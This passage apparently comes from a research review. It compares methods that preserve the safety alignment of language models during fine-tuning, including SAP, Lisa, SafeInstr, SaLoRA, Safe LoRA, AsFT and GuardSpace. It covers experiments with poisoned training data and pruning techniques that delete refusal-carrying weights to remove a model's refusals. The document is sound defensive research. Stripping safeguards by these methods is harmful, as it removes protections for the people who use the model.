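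V can therefore redirect learning only when the model has a harmless way to do the task. Otherwise, V can only slow the harmful change. The measured cosines of around 0.3 suggest that Alpaca leaves plenty of room for redirection. *Safety Offset Learning* examines training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse. This training may leave much less room, because the task itself is to refuse less often.

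## Does SAP keep models safe in practice?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned with SAP gave fewer harmful answers than models fine-tuned without it. Two other groups have since tested the method. One found that SAP helped with finance data but hurt with medical data. The other found that it barely improved on plain SFT.

### The main comparison

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 Alpaca examples each. They then gave each model 1,000 harmful requests, half from AdvBench and half from BeaverTails, and used a moderation model to flag unsafe answers and get the harmful score (HS). To check whether the models had also learned the task, they used BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches the meaning of a reference answer.

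The experiments compared SAP with four other defences. SAFT filters the training data, and here it discarded 30% of the examples. Lisa alternates between safety training and the user's task, here with one safety step for every ten task steps. SafeInstr mixes safe answers to harmful requests into the data, and here these made up 3% of the total, or about 60 examples. SaLoRA is a form of LoRA that restricts the update to directions meant not to affect safety. The revised paper of April 2026 adds Vaccine and Booster. Booster prepares a model before release by training it to withstand a simulated harmful update.

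| Method | HS, Llama2-7B | HS, Vicuna-7B | HS, Qwen2.5-7B | Average HS | Average BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.9% | 32.3% | 34.3% | 32.5% | 0.456 |
| SFT | 33.1% | 40.5% | 38.7% | 37.4% | 0.516 |
| SAFT | 31.1% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 0.495 |
| SaLoRA | 29.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 0.503 |
| SafeInstr | 28.9% | 27.2% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 0.511 |
| Lisa | 25.4% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 25.9% | 0.501 |
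| SAP | 22.6% | 24.9% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 0.519 |

SAP had the lowest harmful score on every model, and its answers to Alpaca tasks were as good as SFT's. The average task loss was almost identical, at 5.54 with SAP and 5.55 with SFT. In the two-weight example, a large perturbation kept the model safer mainly by stopping it from learning, but these figures show no sign that SAP did the same. SAFT did poorly because Alpaca contains very little for a filter to catch, and most of what it removed was useful.

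The starting scores are high for models with safety training. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the first model, Llama2-7B, is the chat version, and their judge and requests differ from those in other studies.

SAP also kept Llama-2 safer than SFT did on other data. After the model learned to summarise chats (Samsum), its harmful score was 21.7% with SAP and 35.4% with SFT. After it learned to answer patients' questions (ChatDoctor), the scores were 20.8% and 27.3%. On five tasks in which the model only has to pick an answer or a label, such as sorting news stories by topic, the average harmful score was 24.9% with SAP, 28.9% with Lisa and 31.6% with SFT. SAP also had the best average accuracy on these tasks, at 70.1%, slightly above SFT and more than five points above Lisa. The one exception on safety was HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage, where Lisa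 and SaLoRA had slightly lower harmful scores than SAP. Raising the rank of LoRA from 8 to 16 or 32 made little difference.

The revised paper also covers a larger model, Llama2-13B, and full fine-tuning of a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. Full fine-tuning matters because it eliminated far more refusals than LoRA did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But results from a 0.6-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about models ten times its size.

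SAP takes about 2.5 times as long per training step as SFT and uses less than 2% more GPU memory. At 1.09 seconds a step, one pass over 2,000 examples takes under four minutes, so the extra time only matters for much larger jobs.

### How much could be chance?

A score based on 1,000 requests would come out slightly differently with another 1,000. If two scores p₁ and p₂ come from independent random samples of n requests each, the standard error of their difference is

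SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For SFT and SAP on Llama-2, p₁ is 0.331 and p₂ is 0.226, which gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The difference of 10.5 points is about five standard errors, so the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain it. SAP's lead over Lisa on the same model is 2.8 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

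The formula is only a rough guide. Both models answered the same requests, so comparing them request by request would usually be more sensitive, but that requires the verdict on each response. The formula also ignores variation between training runs, which can easily be as large as the variation it includes.

Other results make the lead over Lisa more believable. Across three models, eight datasets, three LoRA ranks and three levels of poisoning, SAP scored lower than Lisa in 14 of 15 conditions. The conditions are far from independent, because they share test requests and most use Llama-2, but luck in a single run wouldn't produce such a consistent ranking.

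However, SAP had an advantage in tuning. Wu and colleagues ran the rival methods with the default settings from each method's official code, but they based their recommended layers for SAP on harmful scores. For Llama-2 they report twelve combinations of layers and step size β. The default combination had a harmful score of 22.6%, the second lowest of the twelve, and the average was 23.9%. All twelve beat SFT by at least 7.8 points, so SAP's lead over SFT doesn't depend on which of them is used. All twelve also beat Lisa's 25.4%, but two by only 0.1 points. A typical SAP setting is probably one or two points better than Lisa on this model, and nobody knows how much Lisa would improve with the same amount of tuning.

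A more basic problem with the Llama-2 experiments is that fine-tuning on clean data often did hardly any damage for a defence to prevent. SFT on Alpaca raised the model's harmful score by only 2.2 points, about one standard error. The average rise on the five labelling tasks was 0.7 points, and on ChatDoctor the score fell. Clean data clearly damaged Vicuna, though, raising its score by 8.2 points.

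### Preventing damage or adding safety

SAP nevertheless lowered Llama-2's harmful score substantially, so it must do more than prevent damage. Averaged over the three models, SFT raised the score by 4.9 points from its starting level, while SAP lowered it by 9.4. About two thirds of the gap between SAP and SFT therefore comes from SAP making the models safer than they were before fine-tuning.

SAP's drop below the starting score probably comes from the 50 contrastive pairs, the only part of its training data that shows how to answer harmful requests safely. Lisa and SafeInstr, which train directly on safe answers, also end well below the starting score, while SAFT, which only removes training examples, ends slightly above it. These results suggest that SAP works partly as extra, indirect safety training.

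If so, the natural comparison is with direct safety training on a similar number of examples, and SafeInstr comes close to that. It uses about 60 safe answers and produces a drop of 11.2 points relative to SFT, compared with 14.4 for SAP. A much simpler method therefore provides most of the benefit, at least on clean data. SAP's extra 3.1 points may still be worth having, but they require a training run 2.5 times as long.

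The theory behind SAP doesn't explain the added safety. L_su was still negative on balance when SAP trained Llama-2, so by the derivation the model should have become somewhat less safe, but its harmful score fell by 8.3 points. This may be partly because the derivation doesn't cover AdamW, and partly because it uses the loss on 50 pairs, while the harmful score comes from a judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers.

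The step size β raises a similar doubt. To a first approximation, the safety that V adds in one step is proportional to β. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 makes V about five times larger, so the effect should grow noticeably. But the harmful score, averaged over four choices of layers, was 23.9% with β at 0.02, 23.1% at 0.05 and 24.7% at 0.1. With β at zero, SAP reduces to SFT, which scored 33.1%, so nearly all of the benefit is already present at 0.02.

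The choice of layers also made little difference, except that late layers were less useful. At the default β, perturbing layers 11 to 20 gave a score of 22.6%, layers 1 to 10 gave 22.7%, and all layers together gave 22.9%. Two layers could be enough, since perturbing only layers 13 and 19 gave 20.9% with β at 0.2. Perturbing layers 23 and 29, however, left the score between 27% and 28% at every β tried.

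These flat results mean that SAP needs little tuning, but they are harder to interpret as evidence for the mechanism. The protection may saturate at a very small V. Alternatively, much of it may be a side effect of disturbing the hidden states during training, in which case the direction of V matters less than the theory implies.

A control that replaced V at each step with a random vector of the same size, and changed nothing else, would separate these explanations. If the harmful score stayed near 33%, the benefit would come from the direction of V, but if it fell to 25%, most of the benefit would come from noise. Wu and colleagues report no such control. They test "random" layers, but SAP still computes V for those layers in the usual way.

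A lower harmful score can also come from excessive caution. One example request in the paper asks how a car can be stolen, which a worried owner might ask. The SFT model gave a short list that included hotwiring and devices that mimic a key fob, and the judge flagged it. The SAP and Lisa models refused, and the judge counted both refusals as harmless, though many people would prefer the SFT model's answer. The good results on Alpaca show that SAP's models still do ordinary tasks, but Alpaca contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

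### Poisoned data and later attacks

Poisoned data are a better test of protection than clean data because SFT on them does substantial damage. Wu and colleagues added harmful examples to Alpaca until they made up 5%, 15% or 25% of the training set, and fine-tuned Llama-2 on each mixture. The last column of the table shows how much the harmful score rises from clean data to 25% poisoned data.

| Method | Clean | 5% poison | 15% poison | 25% poison | Rise, in points |
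|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.1% | 37.4% | 43.8% | 47.4% | 14.3 |
| Lisa | 25.4% | 32.8% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 14.0 |
| SaLoRA | 29.2% | 31.3% | 35.0% | 38.1% | 8.9 |
| SAFT | 31.1% | 34.1% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 6.5 |
| SafeInstr | 28.9% | 27.7% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 3.3 |
| SAP | 22.6% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 6.5 |

SAP has the lowest score in every column, and even with 25% poisoned data it ends slightly below Llama-2's initial 30.9%. The rise in score from clean to poisoned data is a better measure of protection, because it excludes the safety that a method adds on clean data. SAP's score rises less than half as much as SFT's, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. This is probably the paper's best evidence that SAP blocks harmful learning.

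Lisa was SAP's closest rival on clean data, but poisoned data raised its score as much as SFT's. SafeInstr's score rose the least, by 3.3 points, although the difference from SAP's 6.5 is well within sampling error. Adding a few dozen safe answers to the training data, as SafeInstr does, seems to protect against poisoned data about as well as SAP does.

SAP can also be combined with other methods. With 25% poisoned data, SAP and Lisa together gave a harmful score of 25.5%, lower than either alone. Adding SafeInstr to SAP brought the score to 27.7%, while adding SAFT made no real difference.

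Wu and colleagues also tested whether SAP protects a model against later harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on a harmless task, with or without SAP, and then trained it on harmful data from AdvBench without any defence, as an attacker who had downloaded the weights could. The models trained with SAP gave fewer harmful answers during the first eight steps of the attack. Among models that had learned instruction-following tasks, those trained with SAP still had an advantage of about five points after 100 steps.

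That advantage had averaged about ten points before the attack, so half of it was gone after 100 steps, and an attacker can train for longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that SAP leaves L_su high, which would make later training safer. But a model that starts ten points ahead may stay ahead for a while even if it resists the attack no better than the other. A fairer test would start both models from the same harmful score. AdvBench also supplies half of the test requests, so the attack trains the model on much the same material that the test uses.

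### Tests by other groups

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes keeping a model close to a frozen, safe copy of itself during fine-tuning. For comparison, it reports attack success rates (ASR) for several earlier defences after fine-tuning on harmless medical and financial data. These include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, and RepNoise, which tries to remove harmful information from hidden states before the model is released. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 4.5% of harmful requests.

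| Method | ASR, medicine | ASR, finance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14% | 81% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10% | 88.5% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |

SAP was 7.5 points worse than SFT in medicine and 7.5 points better in finance, so on average it made no difference. Every figure is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 requests. At that size, each difference is a little under two standard errors. The result is compatible with a small benefit from SAP, but not with one large enough to make the finance model usable, since that model complies with 73.5% of harmful requests and has lost nearly all of its safety training.

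The medical result is a particular problem for SAP because Wu and colleagues also used medical data. On ChatDoctor, they measured a harmful score 6.5 points lower with SAP than with SFT.

The two groups may not have tested the same method. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* describes SAP as relying on a safety probe trained on harmful examples. On harmless data, according to the abstract, this probe never activates and the perturbations point in arbitrary directions. The published SAP algorithm has no trained probe, and it gets the harmful direction from contrastive pairs, whatever the task data contain. If the abstract merely describes SAP badly and the experiments ran the published algorithm, the results are evidence against SAP. If the experiments used a trained classifier, they tested a different method under SAP's name. No full paper or code that would settle the question seems to be public.

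If the abstract accurately describes what was tested, perturbations in arbitrary directions gave no protection on average. This is roughly the control that the SAP paper lacks, so the result would be modest support for the view that the direction of V matters.

The abstract's account of Vaccine has a similar problem, because it describes a perturbation along the gradient of the task loss, whereas the original method uses the safety-training loss. Using the task loss teaches the model to perform the task under perturbation but does not train it to stay safe. The 99% ASR is therefore evidence against using Vaccine this way, but it provides little evidence about the original method.

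Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) provide a second independent test in *SafeTune*. They built a software library that runs many published defences on the same models and scores them on the same seven benchmarks. The main measure is the average refusal rate on harmful requests, so higher is safer. They report that SAP and six other training-time defences, including Lisa, "barely exceed undefended SFT" and do not carry over from one model family to another. The average refusal rate for this group was at most 0.22.

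This is more informative than the abstract, since Seth and colleagues review their implementations against the original papers and record known departures. But 0.22 is a single upper limit for seven methods, and it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They fine-tuned 16 combinations of model and dataset without a defence, and 15 still refused more than a third of harmful requests. Only Llama-3.2-3B trained on code fell lower, to 0.136. A score of 0.22 would be slightly above undefended SFT only in that case, and much worse in the other 15. The comparison may therefore be based on that case, or on separate SFT runs that Seth and colleagues matched to each defence by number of steps. Each result also comes from a single run.

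One training-time entry in the library, labelled "SafeGrad/Vaccine", raised the refusal rate of the same code-trained Llama model from 0.136 to 0.890, and that of Llama-3.1-8B trained on legal text from 0.519 to 0.936. SafeGrad is the method from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. If the entry is mainly gradient surgery, the result suggests that correcting the weight update directly works better than SAP's indirect approach through hidden states, but the joint label makes this uncertain. If Vaccine contributed, its success here is very hard to reconcile with its ASR of 99% in the other test.

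Results for the other defences vary almost as much between studies. *Safety Anchor* (2026), a separate paper despite the similar name, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data with 5% to 30% poison. The average harmful score was 69.0% with SFT, 62.8% with Vaccine, 61.1% with Booster and 34.8% with Lisa. Lisa, which Seth and colleagues put in the same weak group as SAP, therefore roughly halved the score in this study. As in the SAP paper, Lisa's protection weakened as the share of poison grew, with the harmful score rising from 26.3% at 5% poison to 45.0% at 30%.

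Booster and a targeted variant of Vaccine look much better in *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that alter a model's weights. *TamperBench* first tested each defence in a setting similar to the one its inventors had used. With Booster, a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B produced a harmfulness score of 0.03 instead of 0.18. With Targeted Vaccine and 10% poisoned data, the harmfulness rate was 7%, lower than the roughly 15% in the original paper. Both defences evidently work under some conditions, so their weak results elsewhere must be partly due to changes in model, data or settings.

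The same may be true of SAP. Replicating the Llama-2 experiment would show whether the poor independent results come from new conditions or a different implementation. Wu and colleagues have published their code, and the main run takes minutes on one GPU, so replicating it with several random seeds and a random-perturbation control would take very little effort or compute.

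## Can safety be kept by protecting the weights that carry it?

SAP lets fine-tuning change every weight and tries to make the changes safer. A more direct idea is to find the weights that a model relies on to refuse and freeze them during fine-tuning. This can work only if researchers can find those weights and the model can learn its new task without changing them.

### Finding the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, borrowed a technique from pruning, which deletes unimportant weights to make a model smaller. They gave each weight w the score

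score(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on one example and the average runs over a sample of examples. The product estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. Wei and colleagues scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions with their answers.

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores removed the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Refusals are language too, so many of the weights they need are also needed for every other answer. Wei and colleagues therefore selected only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting these, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. Guessing scores about 38%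 on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

A second version of the method, which gives a cleaner result, splits each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks. It looks for components that matter for refusals and are orthogonal to those that matter most for ordinary answers. Removing the top six of these components raised the attack success rate on plain requests from zero to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

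Wei and colleagues also used probe classifiers to look for the parts of the model that matter for safety. Probes on more than half of its 1,024 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet deleting the heads with the best probes damaged safety less than deleting the weights chosen by score, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. A head can contain information about harm that isn't necessary for refusal.

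Other researchers have looked for larger units. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, looks for whole rows or columns of a weight matrix that consistently matter when the model handles harmful requests. These "safety neurons" make up less than 1% of the parameters and sit mostly in the attention layers. (Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight.) *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests layer by layer, finds a run of middle layers where they begin to separate, and proposes freezing those layers during fine-tuning. All three studies find that the important part is small, but the locations they identify don't match very well.

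### Freezing them

Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned the other weights on a few Alpaca examples, and then measured the attack success rate (ASR).

| Share of weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

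Freezing helped only in the shortest run, where freezing two thirds of the model lowered the ASR by five points after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Wei and colleagues call the experiment a fine-tuning attack, but the Alpaca data is harmless, so the experiment shows that freezing fails under benign fine-tuning. Freezing would presumably do no better against harmful examples, which train the model directly to comply with harmful requests.

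This is consistent with the deletion experiments because the two test different things. Deleting a weight shows that the model needs it to refuse. Freezing it would keep the model safe only if nothing else could stop the refusal. Suppose a refusal depends on r·h, where r is a frozen weight and h is a hidden state computed by earlier layers. If r stays at 1 while training lowers h from 1 to 0.2, r·h falls by four fifths even though no protected weight has changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

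### Restricting the direction of the update

A less restrictive option lets all the trained weights move, but only in some directions. Developers of open models often publish both the base model and the chat model made from it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's shows what safety training changed, mixed with the other changes that turned the base model into an assistant. *Safe LoRA* (2024), by Hsu and colleagues, uses this difference as a guide to which updates are safe.

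The basic operation is a projection. If d is the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, then

P = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

takes any update u and returns Pu, the part of u that lies along d. The rest, u − Pu, is orthogonal to d.

With two weights, let d = (3, 4) and let the proposed fine-tuning update be u = (2, 1). The inner product of d and u is 10, and the inner product of d with itself is 25, so Pu is 0.4 times d, or (1.2, 1.6). The rest of u is (0.8, −0.6). The three best-known methods of this kind treat these two parts differently.

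Safe LoRA is applied after ordinary LoRA training. According to Ao, Dong and colleagues in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, it projects each layer's update and measures the cosine similarity between the original and the projection. In the example, the cosine between u and Pu is 0.89. If this is below the chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces u = (2, 1) with Pu = (1.2, 1.6). Ao and colleagues use a different distance measure and delete the whole update in any layer where the distance is too large.

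Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training. They add a penalty to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the change in the weights, I is the identity matrix and λ is 1 by default. The penalty discourages movement orthogonal to d but does not forbid it. If the task loss in the example were half the squared distance from (2, 1), training would keep all of the component of (2, 1) along d and one third of the orthogonal component, and end at about (1.47, 1.40).

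*SaLoRA* (2025) does nearly the reverse of AsFT. It runs harmful prompts through the original model and records the main directions of each layer's output. It then puts a fixed matrix C after the LoRA adapter to remove those directions from the adapter's output. The layer's weights become W + CBA, where B and A are the usual trained matrices. If d were one of SaLoRA's protected directions, SaLoRA would keep (0.8, −0.6), the part that AsFT penalises.

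The two approaches are compatible because they derive their directions differently. Safe LoRA and AsFT treat d as the direction in which safety training has already moved the weights, so moving further along it should be safe. SaLoRA treats its directions as ones that refusals depend on, so any change along them is a risk. But the two approaches can't both rely on the general idea that safety occupies certain directions and orthogonal updates are harmless, because AsFT treats updates orthogonal to d as the dangerous ones.

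Yang and colleagues support their choice with two measurements. Llama-2 stayed safe when they moved its weights a long way along d, but quickly became unsafe when they moved them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They also found a cosine of about 0.0006 between d and the harmful updates, smaller than the 0.0085 for random directions, and concluded that harmful updates lie in the space orthogonal to d. The first measurement is useful evidence, but the second is weak because in a space with millions of dimensions almost any direction is nearly orthogonal to d, including those of harmless updates. The small cosine does suggest that harmful fine-tuning isn't simply safety training in reverse, which would give a strongly negative cosine.

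The formula for P also gives extreme results at this scale. If d is one long vector, it is a single direction among millions, so the AsFT penalty is close to a penalty on any change to the weights. If d is an invertible square matrix of weight differences, P is the identity, so every update passes through unchanged and the penalty is always zero. A useful method has to fall between these extremes, using a low-rank or approximate version of d. A plain penalty on update size would be a good control for AsFT because it would show how much the direction matters.

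### GuardSpace and the null space

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, set a stricter condition with their method, GuardSpace: the adapter should have no effect at all on harmful prompts. They run a few hundred such prompts through the original model and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix X. They then find the directions in which X has no component. These make up its null space. If P now stands for the projection onto that space, each layer computes

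(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

because PX is zero. Training can change B and A as much as it likes, and the layer's output on those prompts stays the same. (W′ is the original weight matrix, adjusted so that the model starts out unchanged.)

Suppose hidden states have two entries and every sampled harmful prompt produces a multiple of (1, 1). Fine-tuning learns an adapter with the single row (0.4, 0.2), which would change the output on (1, 1) by 0.6. GuardSpace's projection turns the row into (0.1, −0.1), which reduces that change to zero. For a harmless input of (1, −1), which is unlike the harmful ones, the adapter adds 0.2 with or without the projection, so the model learns this part of the task in full. For a harmless input of (1, 0.8), which closely resembles the harmful ones, the projection shrinks the adapter's effect from 0.56 to 0.02 and so prevents nearly all learning.

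The guarantee extends from one layer to the whole model. If the first layer's output on a harmful prompt is unchanged, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the last layer. The model must then begin its answer to that prompt as the original did. This is valuable if Qi and colleagues are right that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover the later tokens of the answer, or harmful prompts unlike those in the sample.

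In practice the guarantee must be approximate. Zhang and colleagues use 520 prompts, and a hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries. At only eight tokens each, the prompts would supply 4,160 vectors, usually enough to span the whole space and leave no exact null space. An implementation then has to treat small components as zero. Using more prompts lowered the harmful score (HS) after fine-tuning, from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

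The second part of GuardSpace sets the adapter's starting point. It splits the original weights into components, ranks them by how much they contribute to the layer's output on harmful prompts, and starts the adapter from the 128 least important ones. This starting point matters little. On maths problems with 10% harmful examples, the HS was 3.6% with both parts, 5.2% with the projection alone and 52.0% with the starting point alone, compared with 56.0% for plain LoRA.

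### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training sets had 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic and solving grade-school maths problems.

| Method | HS, sentiment | HS, news | HS, maths | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 35.8% |
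| LoRA | 48.0% | 17.6% | 56.0% | 67.5% |
| SafeInstr | 9.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 65.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2% | 5.6% | 36.0% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | 6.0% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 67.9% |
| GuardSpace | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 69.8% |

GuardSpace kept the model about as safe as it was at the start, and its models learned the tasks slightly better than those trained with plain LoRA. The figures suggest that the test had 250 requests. If so, GuardSpace's safety advantage over AsFT on maths is more than four standard errors, but its advantage on news could easily be chance. GuardSpace also stayed safe as the share of harmful examples grew. With 20% in the maths data, its HS was 2.4%, compared with 20.8% for AsFT and 60.0% for LoRA.

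The comparison is less fair to SafeInstr, a simple method that adds safe answers to the training data. Zhang and colleagues used ten safe answers here, 10% of the number of harmful examples, and these cut the HS on maths from 56.0% to 17.6%. GuardSpace used 520 harmful prompts to build its projection and another 520 for its starting point, although it needs no answers to them. A SafeInstr run with several hundred refusals would be a much better test of whether the projection is worth the extra work.

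At least some of these figures are not an independent test of Safe LoRA and AsFT. The harmful scores and accuracies on news for every rival method exactly match those Yang and colleagues published in their AsFT paper. Zhang and colleagues followed the same set-up and probably copied the numbers. The evidence for AsFT on news and the evidence for GuardSpace therefore still come from each method's own inventors.

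In Yang and colleagues' experiments, AsFT averaged an HS of 4.1% on news data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples. Safe LoRA averaged 6.8% and plain SFT 21.5%. Safe LoRA's models were two to three points less accurate than the others. On clean news data, Safe LoRA and SFT had identical safety and accuracy scores, so the projection made no measurable difference. AsFT's HS rose to 14.4% when the harmful examples came from a different dataset, BeaverTails, compared with 37.2% for SFT.

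Li and colleagues gave SaLoRA a more independent test in their 2026 survey. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 5,000 examples, then measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered.

| Model and data | ASR before | ASR, LoRA | ASR, SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, clean Alpaca | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen, clean Alpaca | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama, 5% harmful | 18% | 96% | 84% |
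| Qwen, 5% harmful | 0% | 94% | 88% |

Li and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA suits benign fine-tuning and offers only partial protection against harmful data. They are right about harmful data. The improvement is about three standard errors for Llama and one and a half for Qwen, but a model that answers 84% of harmful requests is still unsafe. Their conclusion about benign fine-tuning is not well supported. Plain LoRA did no damage on the clean data either, and Llama even refused more often after ordinary fine-tuning than before it, so these results can't show whether SaLoRA prevents damage.

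Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out of their comparison because its results were consistently worse than those of every other method they tested. They give no numbers, and a failed reproduction can result from a mistake in the code. But SaLoRA also gave only moderate protection against poisoned data in Wu and colleagues' comparison with SAP.

### Can training bend towards unsafe directions?

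SaLoRA and GuardSpace both calculate their protected directions once, from the original model, so they are fixed protections, the kind that Springer and colleagues expect to fail as the path of training bends. Their theory starts from the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities for safe answers respond to small changes in the weights. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

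½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Directions with large eigenvalues of F are the sensitive ones. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would hardly touch them. The expected share of a random update's squared length that falls within d directions out of n is d/n. For 100 sensitive directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about six millionths. Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this, and Springer and colleagues set out three conditions under which it would do so even from a harmless-looking start:

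1. Sensitivity is concentrated. A few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. The start is orthogonal. The first gradient of the task loss, g, has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature couples the two. As the model moves, its gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and only y affects safety. Let the task loss be −x + xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. But the gradient for y equals x, so once x has grown, training also pushes y down. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the loss of safety is ½y², it is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

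That is the t⁴ law. It applies only to the early part of training, and only when the start is very close to orthogonal.

Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as an example of the natural defence that curvature would defeat unless the projections are constantly updated. But GuardSpace applies its projection throughout training. On the prompts it was built from, the model's output doesn't depend on the adapter, apart from the approximation in the null space, so curvature has no effect there. The real danger is that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so that x starts to matter for safety too. Springer and colleagues treat this rotation as a small correction to their main result, and it is the least developed part of their theory even though it is the part that would threaten a constant projection.

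#### What they measured

The experiments test some of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fall steeply, as the first condition requires. The method explains part of this fall, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, but it doesn't explain the steep fall among the largest ones.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from the final weight changes. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning, risky financial advice and bad medical advice led to average ratings between 3.7 and 3.9 and had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data. Chat summaries and random samples of Alpaca or maths problems had much lower overlap. The main exception was 100 Alpaca examples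 chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. They raised the ratings to about 3.7, but their overlap score was similar to those of the benign sets.

Springer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the score fails with LoRA. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original F a poor guide, or curvature may matter more when training can move only in a few directions. The failure limits the score's use here, because GuardSpace, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA were all designed for LoRA.

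The score has two further weaknesses. It grows with the square of the size of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights further gets a higher score whatever the direction. It also requires the finished weight changes, so a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training. None of these experiments measures γ, which Springer and colleagues say takes too much compute to calculate, or checks whether damage grows as t⁴. The curvature theory is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the mechanism in a language model.

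#### Does fine-tuning start out orthogonal?

Wu and colleagues report a cosine above 0.3 between Alpaca updates and the harmful-critical direction, which looks like a direct counterexample to the second condition. If it is, curvature isn't needed to explain the damage Alpaca does.

The two measurements differ slightly, though. Wu and colleagues use one direction, the gradient of a loss that compares safe answers with harmful ones. Springer and colleagues use a set of directions to which safe answers are most sensitive. Springer and colleagues' theory also assumes that the original model is already optimal on safe answers. If so, the gradient from those answers is zero on average, and only the harmful answers contribute to Wu and colleagues' direction. An update could therefore have a large overlap with the single direction and a small overlap with the set, or the reverse. Computing both overlaps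 on the same model and data would show whether this happens, and would take fairly little compute.

If fine-tuning updates start out orthogonal to the directions that carry safety, SAP has almost nothing to correct in the first steps and must correct any overlap as it develops. If they overlap from the start, SAP can correct the overlap immediately, but simpler methods can also remove it directly.

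### Is there a separate safety subspace at all?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a chosen set of directions. A projection can protect safety with little harm to the model's other abilities only if safety lies in a subspace that those abilities mostly don't use. They looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

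Their main candidate was the same difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA uses. They took its strongest directions as the candidate subspace and fine-tuned each model on maths problems, on harmful answers, and on a mixture with 20% harmful data. The subspace contained about the same share of the squared length of the maths updates as of the harmful updates, and a random subspace of the same size contained just as much. The strongest directions affected behaviour more than random ones did, but they made maths updates more useful as well as making harmful updates more harmful.

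The mixture most closely resembles what a defence would face. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace, maths accuracy and harmfulness both fell. The strongest alignment directions were worse than random ones for filtering out harm, because removing them lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount.

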